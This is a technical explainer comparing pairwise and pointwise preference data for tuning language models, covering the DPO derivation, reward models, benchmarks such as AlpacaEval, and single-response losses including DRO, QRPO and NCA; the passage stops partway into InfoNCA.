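# Preference data formats in DPO and RLHF: paired comparisons, labels on single responses, and training on one preference

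## Preference data and the methods that train on it

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. This gives it knowledge and fluency, but the model imitates poor writing as readily as good. Developers therefore tune it further on preference data, which are judgements of its answers made by people or other AI models. Some judgements compare two answers to the same question, and others grade a single answer.

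The best-known way to train on preference judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a separate scoring network to the judgements and then trains the language model to score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the language model directly on the judgements, without a scoring network. The format of the data determines which of these methods a developer can use. It may also affect whether the tuned model can still give a short answer to someone who wants one.

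### One prompt, labelled four ways

Suppose a user asks why bread dough has to rest before baking. A detailed answer runs to three paragraphs on yeast, gas and gluten, with advice on timing and room temperature. A concise answer has one sentence: the yeast needs time to fill the dough with gas, which makes the bread light. Both are correct. One annotator could, without any inconsistency, produce all of these labels:

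| Form of label | Detailed answer | Concise answer |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | better | worse |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Thumbs up or down | up | up |
| Attribute ratings from 0 to 4 | helpfulness 3, verbosity 4 | helpfulness 3, verbosity 1 |

The comparison is pairwise data because it records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Everything else in the table is pointwise data, because each judgement concerns one response. The labels also differ in whether they give only an order or also a size, and in how many qualities the annotator judged. Discussions of "pairwise versus pointwise" often conflate these differences with the number of responses each judgement covers.

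Even the number of responses, which seems the simplest of these distinctions, does not always separate datasets cleanly. Annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the developers split each ranking into pairs, which gives 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, has a separate rating for every response, but annotators rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other so that a much better response would get a much higher score. The ratings are pointwise in format, although the annotators made them with a comparison in mind.

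Ordinal labels give only an order, while cardinal labels also give the size of the difference. Pairwise data can include this size. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to choose among "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in either direction, with no option for a tie. Developers often discard this information. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that Anthropic in its early work collected comparisons on an eight-point scale and then reduced them to a binary signal for training. Meta used the size in training Llama 2, requiring a wider gap in score where the preference was stronger. According to Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, the Llama 3 team removed this requirement after seeing diminishing gains at larger scale.

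Pointwise data can fail to show how good a response is. A thumbs up, for example, does not distinguish an adequate answer from a superb one. It is doubtful that even a five-point rating is cardinal, meaning that equal steps on the scale represent equal differences in quality. Stanford's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a textbook on learning from human preferences, says ratings carry cardinal information but warns of calibration problems, since one person's 3 may be another's 4. Wang, Dong and colleagues call their scores ordinal, yet they train on them with squared error, which treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, so the size of each step is partly an assumption of the training method.

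Preference datasets also differ in how many qualities annotators judge. In most paired comparisons, annotators judge which response is better overall, and most thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels also reflect overall quality. HelpSteer2 has five ratings per response, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Paired comparisons can cover several qualities too. For example, an annotator could say which of the two bread answers is more accurate and, separately, which is more concise. A dataset of overall comparisons therefore differs from a dataset of attribute ratings in at least two ways, the format and the number of qualities, so if a model trained on one of them behaves better, the format alone may not be the reason.

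Comparisons became the usual choice largely because people find them easier to make than ratings. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) gives the example of a summary, which is hard to score because its absolute quality depends on coherence, faithfulness and conciseness at once. Lambert describes training on rankings as common practice, with ratings mostly kept as metadata. Developers can also convert ratings into pairs. With UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, some have paired the highest-rated response to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. This method can miss preferences, as in the bread example, where two answers rated 4 yield no pair even though the annotator preferred one. Converting pairs into ratings is harder, because a preference between two responses doesn't show whether either was good.

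### Rewards, the reference model and beta

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and one response and returns a number, the reward. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into a score. To fit such a model to comparisons they need an assumption about how rewards produce choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring response A to response B a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

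$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *r* the reward. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to the rewards of both bread answers would leave these chances the same. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under this formula.

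The language model then has to earn a high reward without drifting too far from where it began. Its starting point, which developers freeze and keep for comparison, is the reference model. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where π is the model in training, π_ref the reference model and *y* a response that π generates. The KL term (for Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the two models' probabilities have moved apart: it is the average, over the trained model's own responses, of the logarithm of its probability for the response divided by the reference model's. Beta sets the price of that movement. If training has made a response ten times as probable as before, the logarithm is about 2.3, so the response pays a penalty of 0.23 with a beta of 0.1 and 1.15 with a beta of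 0.5. A small beta lets the reward move the model further. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for having the penalty at all. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from, and without a penalty the language model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

### Three training routes

The usual form of RLHF starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good example answers. The fine-tuned model then produces pairs of responses, annotators choose between them, and developers fit a reward model to the choices. In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Fitting a reward model to comparisons remains standard, and *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) presents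 it as the first step of the classical pipeline.

Direct losses train without a reward model or newly sampled responses. For each pair in a fixed dataset, DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model's probabilities. It has the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF, but an algebraic step removes the separate reward. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes DPO as the most widely adopted method of preference training because it is simple and efficient. Other direct losses accept labels on single responses, such as the thumbs up and thumbs down used by Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). Lambert reports in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that several comparisons put reinforcement learning slightly ahead of DPO, and one suspected reason is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own fresh responses.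 Comparing RLHF with DPO is therefore a poor test of data formats, because the methods differ in much more than format.

Attribute-conditioned training puts the labels into the input. During training, the model receives the prompt and annotators' ratings of a response, such as helpfulness 3 and verbosity 1, and learns to produce that response. After training, a user or developer specifies the ratings they want. NVIDIA researchers collected the ratings in *HelpSteer* (2023) for SteerLM, a method of this kind. In the bread example, the model can learn from both answers, each paired with its own ratings, without either being marked as rejected.

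### Whether RLHF uses pointwise data

RLHF's human data are pairwise, like DPO's, and are used to train a reward model that then scores single responses. Some accounts instead contrast DPO's pairs with RLHF's pointwise data. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) classifies RLHF under point-wise feedback because its reinforcement learning stage uses a reward for each single response. This is accurate for that stage, but the survey also describes annotators ranking outputs and a reward model learning from preferred and rejected responses, as in the Bradley-Terry formula above. Another survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), treats DPO as taking the same pairwise data as RLHF.

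RLHF can also use pointwise labels, although its most common form does not, because the reinforcement learning stage requires only a number, however developers obtained it. Wang, Dong and colleagues fitted their reward models directly to ratings, with one output for each of the five attributes. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, developers can train an outcome reward model on solutions individually marked right or wrong. The model estimates the probability that a solution is correct.

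### How researchers score the results

Most experiments on these methods report a win rate, which is a pairwise measure. In AlpacaEval, the model under test and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer the same 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model that matches the baseline gets 50%.

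AlpacaEval's judge model tends to favor long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect by comparing the baseline model's ordinary answers with answers it gave under two added instructions. When told to give as much detail as possible, the model had a win rate of 64.3%; when told to be concise but include everything necessary, it had a win rate of 22.9%. The paper corrects for length with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length difference to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With this correction, the detailed answers scored 51.6% and the concise ones 41.9%. The ranking of models also came closer to that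 of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models (the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98). The concise answers still score about eight points below 50%, either because they left out some content or because the correction is incomplete, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which.

Arena-Hard uses 500 harder questions, mostly technical problems, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) filtered from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. A judge model compares each answer with a baseline's on a five-point scale, then repeats the comparison with the order of the answers swapped. Li and colleagues also propose corrections for length and style, so it matters whether an experiment reports the plain or corrected score.

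RewardBench tests reward models on 2,985 tasks, each with a prompt, a better response and a worse one. A reward model passes a task if it scores the better response higher. RewardBench therefore evaluates reward models on pairs even if they were trained on ratings of single responses.

### Two claims

The DPO loss seems to require pairwise data, since it compares a preferred response with a rejected one. But developers may not have to collect the data as pairs, because they can convert ratings into pairs. This leaves the questions of why the loss takes this form and whether a similar loss could pursue the same objective from labels on single responses.

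The other claim is that training on one preference makes concise answers hard to learn. One preference means one overall judgement of quality, with no input specifying which quality someone wants. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that because longer responses tend to be more helpful on average, a reward model trained only on binary choices may treat length as quality, while one that must also predict verbosity can separate the two. This is a possible explanation, and it depends on the data. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was 0.26 in the original HelpSteer but 0.06 in HelpSteer2, where length would do little to predict helpfulness. If annotators preferred short answers, the same mechanism would presumably make detailed answers hard to learn.

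"Hard to learn" is also ambiguous. A tuned model might write longer answers by default but still be able to write a good short one on request, or it might no longer be able to write one at all. The second outcome is much worse for a user, but an ordinary win rate would not reveal it because it scores the model's default answers.

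## Why the DPO loss needs two responses to the same prompt

The DPO loss comes from rearranging the KL-penalised objective behind RLHF. That objective has an exact solution, but the solution contains a sum over every response the model could write, which nobody can compute for real text. The sum is the same for all responses to one prompt, so it cancels when the reward of one is subtracted from the reward of another.

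### From the objective to the loss

For a single prompt *x*, dividing the objective by beta and changing its sign gives a quantity to minimise:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right]$$

The reward term can move inside the logarithm, which puts π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) in the denominator. These products would form a probability distribution if they added to one over all responses. In general they don't, so the next step is to divide them by their total:

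$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad \pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Z(x) is the normalising term, or partition function. The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between π and π\*, minus log Z(x). Training cannot change Z(x), which depends only on the reference model, the rewards and beta. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π\* is the optimal model. Lambert writes out the algebra in full.

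Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which anyone with access to the two models can calculate. The second depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, in which β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so cancels. Rafailov and colleagues therefore substitute the model in training, π_θ, for π\* and maximise the probability of the annotators' choices:

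$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here *y_w* is the preferred response and *y_l* is the rejected one. Training gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward still ranks in the wrong order.

### An example with three responses

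Suppose a model can give only three answers to some prompt, and beta is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.784 | 0.450 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.173 | −0.550 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | 0.074 | 0.042 | −1.550 |

The fourth column adds up to Z, about 1.733, and dividing each entry by this total gives the optimal probabilities. The last column is the logarithm of the optimal probability over the reference probability, which is the implicit reward when beta is 1. Each implicit reward is lower than the response's reward by log Z, or 0.550. The implicit rewards of A and B differ by exactly 1, as their rewards do.

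Suppose a developer has a rating only for B, a reward of 0. Using that rating as the target for the log-ratio would leave B's probability at 0.3, but the optimal value is 0.173. Doing the same for A would give it a probability of 1.36, which is impossible. Whether B's probability should rise or fall also depends on the other responses. If A's reward were −1 instead of 1, Z would fall to 0.558 and B's optimal probability would rise to 0.538, even though B's rating had not changed.

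A single rating is therefore useful only when compared with a baseline, which is β log Z(x). This is a kind of average of the rewards for the reference model's responses to the prompt, weighted towards the highest. Training should make a response more probable if its reward is above the baseline and less probable if it is below. A pair makes the baseline unnecessary because the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards.

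### Why Z(x) is out of reach for real text

Computing Z(x) exactly would require a reward for every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible responses of exactly 100 tokens, and responses can be other lengths too. Z(x) could instead be estimated from a sample, because it equals the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses. But *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) calculates that a usable estimate takes about 10^40 responses if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1. At that β, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's contribution by about 22,000, so nearly all of Z(x) comes from responses with rewards so high that the reference model almost never writes them.

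The number of samples needed depends heavily on beta. With the same distribution of rewards and a beta of 1, a few hundred would be enough. But *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data*, a survey by Szep, Rueckert and colleagues (2024), gives values for DPO from 0.01 to 0.1. At those values, sampling is infeasible unless the rewards have a much narrower spread.

### What the cancellation implies

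Adding the same constant to every reward for one prompt changes neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities nor the optimal model, so DPO loses no information needed to find that model when it ignores the constant. If all three rewards in the example rose by 10, Z would grow by a factor of e^10 and the optimal probabilities would stay the same. Similarly, a lenient annotator's scores of 5 and 4 for the two bread answers imply the same optimal model as a strict annotator's scores of 2 and 1. Rafailov and colleagues prove this in general. They also show that, under mild assumptions, any reward consistent with the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent in the form of an implicit reward, which is the version shifted so that Z equals one, as in the last column of the table.

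The DPO loss needs pairs, but the objective does not. PPO can pursue the same objective with one scored response at a time because it never uses the formula for π\*. A loss can also keep the formula and train on single responses, but then it has to handle Z(x) another way. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) treats Z(x) as an additional quantity to learn during training. KTO and other losses for labels on single responses replace it or work around it.

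Cancelling Z(x) also causes a problem when the data cover few of the possible responses. Suppose annotators compared only A with B. The log-ratios of A and B differ by 1 in the optimal model, but they also differ by 1 in a model that gives A a probability of 0.400, B 0.088 and C 0.512. Both models have the same DPO loss, even though the second has made the preferred response, A, less likely and the worst response, C, the most likely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) warns of this problem with a similar example and proposes an incentive to preserve the combined probability of the two responses in the pair. According to Lambert, DPO does in practice lower the probability of both responses, the rejected one by more, though it is unclear how much harm this does. Comparisons between B and C would rule out the bad model here, but no dataset can include every response to a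 real prompt.

The derivation is exact only for a model that can represent any distribution over responses, which a real network cannot do. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes DPO on such a network as, in effect, projecting the true reward onto the set of rewards that the network can express. The equivalence with RLHF therefore holds for ideal solutions and does not guarantee that actual DPO and RLHF training runs will produce the same model.

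### Turning ratings into pairs

Pairs are easy to make when a prompt has several rated responses. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to score continuations of film reviews and treated the more positive of two as the preferred response. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* describes the general method, which is to sample several responses to each prompt, score them, and form a pair from every two whose scores differ.

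Four responses to one prompt, rated 5, 4, 4 and 1, form six pairs. Five are usable, because the two responses rated 4 tie. Each pair records only which response was rated higher, so DPO treats "5 over 4" the same as "5 over 1". A prompt with only one rated response yields no pairs, so a chat service that shows one answer per question and records a thumbs up or down could use almost none of its data for DPO.

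The conversion also removes the absolute level of the ratings. Matrenok and colleagues object that the loss pushes the two responses in opposite directions even when both are better than what the model currently writes. It also favours one of them when both are poor. Losing the level would be harmless with complete data, because the optimal model depends only on differences between rewards. But the objection is reasonable when the data contains only two of countless possible responses, because the level of their ratings gives information about how they compare with the rest.

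*An offset for the size of the difference.* The loss in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* puts some of the lost information back by requiring a larger gap where the scores differ more:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)-\Delta\big),\qquad \Delta=\alpha\log(s_w-s_l)$$

where *r̂* is the implicit reward, *s* a response's score and α a setting, usually 1. Two ratings one point apart give an offset of zero, which is ordinary DPO. Four points give an offset of 1.39.

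The benefit of the offset was clearest with little data. In an experiment on toxic text, DPO barely reduced toxicity with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while the offset version cut it almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, the difference between the two methods was smaller. The results on summaries, which people had rated on a seven-point scale, are weaker. GPT-4 compared the two methods' outputs on 100 test prompts at five sampling temperatures, and the offset version won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons. With so few prompts, only the 62% is distinguishable from chance. The method still needs two responses with different scores, so it can use the size of a preference but can't use ties or prompts with only one response.

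Developers commonly discard pairs whose two responses are similar in quality. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the Llama 3 team kept only pairs with a clear winner, and that Qwen2's developers used the responses a reward model ranked highest and lowest. To train on ties as well, Chen and colleagues replace the Bradley-Terry model with one of two extensions, by Rao and Kupper (1967) and by Davidson (1970), which assign a probability to a tie as well as to each win. Z(x) still cancels, because both extensions depend only on the difference between rewards. With the parameter settings they chose, two responses with equal rewards tie half of the time. Training widens the reward gap for pairs with a clear winner and shrinks it towards zero for ties.

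A gap of zero means the model should keep the ratio of the two responses' probabilities the same as in the reference model. If the detailed and concise bread answers are both rated 4, training on them as a tie would therefore hold that ratio steady, whereas dropping the pair would let training on other prompts change it.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on translation and summarisation. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst made a clear pair, and the two closest in score made a tie. Adding the ties to ordinary DPO, with the marginally better version as the winner, made translations worse. The two extended losses could train on the ties without this harm. Their best quality was about the same as that of DPO on clear pairs alone, and the model stayed closer to the reference model. The translation ties came from an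 automatic metric and the summary ties from an earlier DPO model, so the experiments do not show how the losses would handle ties that people declare.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

Neither repair helps with a prompt that has only one response. One could pair it with a response to another prompt, but then the normalising terms no longer cancel:

$$r(x_1,y_w)-r(x_2,y_l)=\hat r(x_1,y_w)-\hat r(x_2,y_l)+\beta\log Z(x_1)-\beta\log Z(x_2)$$

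Suppose that every response to a second prompt has a reward of 0. Then Z for that prompt is 1, and the optimal model keeps the reference probabilities. Response A from the example has a reward 1 higher than any of these responses, but its log-ratio under the optimal model is only 0.450 higher. Applying the DPO loss unchanged to such pairs would push this difference towards 1, away from the optimal model.

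Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Preference Optimization*, accept this error and try to keep it small. They compare preferred and rejected responses across all the prompts in a training batch but give more weight to pairs whose prompts are similar in meaning, assuming that such prompts have similar values of Z. This is plausible for two phrasings of one question, but less so for an easy sum and a hard one, which may look much alike even though the reference model earns very different rewards on them.

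*Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2024) introduces joint preference optimisation (JPO), which changes the DPO loss to allow comparisons between responses to different prompts. An annotator sees two prompts, each with a response, and decides which response answers its own prompt better. The loss has the same form as DPO's but uses the model's joint probability of the prompt and response, which is the probability of the response given the prompt multiplied by the probability of the prompt. When the two prompts are identical, the prompt probabilities cancel and the loss reduces to DPO's.

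Bansal and colleagues don't derive this loss from the KL-penalised objective, but a derivation is possible if one treats the prompt and response as a single text that the model generates. There is then one normalising term for all prompts together, which cancels in every comparison. In the optimal model, each response keeps the probability π\*(y|x) it had before, and the probability of each prompt changes in proportion to Z(x):

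$$\frac{p^{*}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}=\frac{Z(x)}{\sum_{x'}p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x')\,Z(x')}$$

The model's probability for the prompt thus absorbs Z(x). In the example, the first prompt would have to become 1.733 times as probable relative to the second to supply the missing 0.550. Training therefore changes the probability the model assigns to users' questions, which is not useful. Adding a constant to the rewards for one prompt also makes a difference now, so annotators have to apply one standard across prompts. Szep and colleagues print the JPO loss with only the probabilities of the responses given their prompts, and that form does not correct for the difference in Z.

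People can often choose between responses to different prompts. Annotators picked a winner in 71% of the joint comparisons where both responses had won, or both had lost, the comparison on their own prompts. They agreed with one another somewhat less than on ordinary pairs (62% against 69% for summaries, and 68.8% against 70.1% for dialogues). Bansal and colleagues concede that some combinations make little sense, such as a question about fried rice beside one about stealing a neighbour's wifi.

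Mistral-7B trained with JPO beat the reference summaries in 72.9% of comparisons, against 67.7% with DPO and 71.4% with KTO. JPO had about twice as many training comparisons as DPO, but it still reached 71.9% with equal amounts of data. ChatGPT both labelled the training data and judged the results, so part of the gain may reflect ChatGPT's particular preferences. For a further test on AlpacaEval, Bansal and colleagues paired a preferred response to one prompt with a rejected response to another, without collecting joint judgements. JPO beat DPO there by 1.8 points in length-controlled win rate. However, in their annotation study, nearly half of the comparisons between a previously preferred and a previously rejected response did not favour the preferred one, so many of the labels in the AlpacaEval test were probably wrong.

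## How labels on single responses can train a model

A rating or a thumbs up covers only one response, so the baseline β log Z(x) no longer cancels. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by training on responses the model has just written. Methods that train on a fixed dataset have to learn the baseline, estimate it, change the reward so the baseline is known, or replace it with a cruder threshold.

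### A reward model fitted to ratings

Developers can fit a reward model to ratings by regression. If *s* is the rating of response *y* to prompt *x*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\big[(r_\phi(x,y)-s)^2\big]$$

where φ stands for the reward model's parameters. Every rated response contributes, even if it is the only response to its prompt or, like the two bread answers rated 4, it ties with another. Squared error pulls the reward towards the average rating, so an answer that half the annotators rate 5 and half rate 1 ends up with a reward near 3. Matrenok and colleagues name ArmoRM and Nemotron-Reward as examples of strong reward models trained by regression.

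In the reinforcement learning stage, the average update to the language model follows this gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\left(r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Subtracting any number that depends only on the prompt from the large bracket leaves this average unchanged, because the model's probabilities always add to one and the average of ∇ log π_θ over its own responses is therefore zero. The baseline β log Z(x) is such a number, so reinforcement learning never has to compute it. But as *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* points out, the average of ∇ log π_θ is no longer zero over stored responses that another model wrote, so leaving out the baseline biases training.

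This route takes a lot of memory and time. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) counts four networks in memory during reinforcement learning: the model in training, the reference model, the reward model and a value function that predicts rewards. DPO needs only the first two. Sampling is also slow, because a language model generates responses one token at a time. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) estimates that sampling is typically 10 to 100 times slower than training.

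The reward model also makes errors, and training can exploit them. Suppose annotators gave slightly higher ratings to longer answers, but no answer they rated ran past one page. The reward model might score a three-page answer higher still, and reinforcement learning would then make such answers more common. The KL penalty limits this increase but doesn't correct the score.

Regression also assumes that annotators use the scale in the same way. If a strict annotator rated most of the concise answers and a lenient annotator rated most of the detailed ones, the reward model would learn to score detailed answers higher. An annotator who compares two answers directly applies the same standard to both.

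### Learning a baseline for each prompt

A direct loss can apply regression to the language model itself. Rearranging the formula for the optimal model gives a target for each response's log-ratio, which is the reward minus the baseline. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* introduces direct reward optimisation (DRO), which replaces the unknown baseline with a learned function V(x):

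$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DRO}}(\pi_\theta,V)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y)-V(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

A second network computes V from the prompt. It trains together with the language model on stored responses and their ratings, so the language model doesn't have to generate responses during training.

In the example with three responses, beta is 1 and the ratings equal the rewards. Suppose the dataset contains A, B and C in proportion to their reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Before training, all log-ratios are zero, so the best V is the average rating, 0.3.

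| Response | Rating | Target log-ratio when V is 0.300 | Target log-ratio when V is 0.550 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.700 | 0.450 |
| B | 0 | −0.300 | −0.550 |
| C | −1 | −1.300 | −1.550 |

The first updates make A more probable and the other two less probable. But the targets in the third column would require probabilities of 1.007, 0.222 and 0.055, which add up to 1.28, so no model can meet them all. Training lowers the loss further by raising V until it reaches log Z, 0.550, where the implied probabilities add up to one. The last column contains the log-ratios of the optimal model.

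The paper proves that this solution is unique if the data cover every response the reference model could write. Real data are far from meeting this condition. If the dataset contained only B, with its rating of 0, the loss would be zero for the correct solution, V = 0.550 and a probability of 0.173. It would also be zero for many other combinations, such as V = 0 and an unchanged probability of 0.3.

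DRO can work with one response per prompt because the same V network serves all prompts. For example, the network can learn from other prompts that easy arithmetic questions usually get high ratings, and set a high baseline for a new one. If it instead memorised the rating of each training prompt, V would account for the whole rating and the language model would learn nothing.

Errors in V matter more when beta is small. If V is too low by 0.1 and beta is 0.1, the target log-ratio is too high by 1, which makes the target probability too large by a factor of 2.7. The paper's bound on the resulting error also grows as beta shrinks, but it falls to zero if the trained model gives responses the same probabilities as the model that generated the data. In that case a wrong baseline V does no harm, for the same reason that reinforcement learning can ignore it.

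### Quantiles in place of rewards

Quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), the method of Matrenok and colleagues, uses the same regression but changes the reward so that Z(x) has a known value. Z(x) depends only on how rewards are distributed over the reference model's responses, so it is easy to calculate if that distribution has a simple form.

QRPO therefore replaces each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. A response that scores at least as high as 90% of them has a quantile of 0.9. If rewards are continuous, the quantiles of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, which gives

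$$Z_q=\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right)$$

The loss subtracts a baseline, β log Z_q, from the response's quantile and takes the squared difference between the result and the implicit reward. With a β of 0.1, the baseline is 0.77. A response at the 77th percentile should keep its probability, one at the 90th should become 3.7 times as probable, and the best should become ten times as probable. A median response should fall to about 7% of its former probability. With a β of 0.003, which Matrenok and colleagues also test, only responses in roughly the top 2% should become more probable.

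Developers estimate the quantiles before training by sampling responses from the reference model and scoring them. Matrenok and colleagues sample 1 to 20 responses per prompt, and they calculate that the error in the estimated quantile causes far less noise than estimating Z(x) from the original rewards. With only one sampled response, the estimated quantile is 1 if the training response scores at least as high and 0 otherwise, so the method compares two responses even though its loss is pointwise.

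QRPO has to score newly sampled responses, so it needs a reward model or an automatic measure, such as the share of test cases that a program passes. A log of users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings or star ratings isn't enough by itself, although developers could fit a reward model to it and score with that. The method then inherits the reward model's errors, but the language model doesn't have to write new responses throughout training.

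Quantiles remove differences in scale and difficulty between prompts, since each response is ranked only against the reference model's responses to the same prompt. They also discard how much better one response is than another, so the best response gets a quantile of 1 whether it is slightly better than the next or much better. The optimal model under QRPO therefore differs from the one defined by the original rewards. Matrenok and colleagues show that using it resembles sampling 1/β + 1 responses from the reference model and keeping the best, or the best of 11 when β is 0.1.

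The formula for Z_q fails when many responses share the same score, as when answers are marked only right or wrong. Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate version for rewards with few possible values, but in that version Z must again be estimated from the sampled responses.

### Several scored responses to one prompt

In datasets such as UltraFeedback, each prompt has four responses with a score for each. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, use the other scores for a prompt to estimate its baseline. Their method, noise contrastive alignment (NCA), imagines a classifier that sees one response and has to guess whether it came from the optimal model or the reference model. The correct odds are e^(r/α)/Z(x), where α is a temperature that sets how sharply the optimal model favours high scores. The trained model's implicit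 reward provides the classifier's guess. For *K* responses with scores r₁ to r_K, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[w_i\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_i)\big)+\frac1K\log\sigma\big(-\hat r(x,y_i)\big)\right],\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

Here *r̂* is the implicit reward. The first term raises it and the second lowers it. At the start of training, a response becomes more probable if its weight *w* is above 1/K, the weight it would have if all scores were equal.

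For four responses rated 5, 4, 4 and 1, with α equal to 1, the weights are 0.57, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.01, so only the first exceeds 0.25. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives target implicit rewards of 0.82, −0.18, −0.18 and −3.18, which are the ratings minus an estimated baseline of 4.18. Unlike ordinary DPO, the loss can therefore use the two tied responses and the size of each gap between ratings.

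Chen, He and colleagues also propose InfoNCA, which tries to identify the response from the optimal model among all *K* candidates:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{InfoNCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\log\frac{e^{\hat r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r(x,y_j)}}$$

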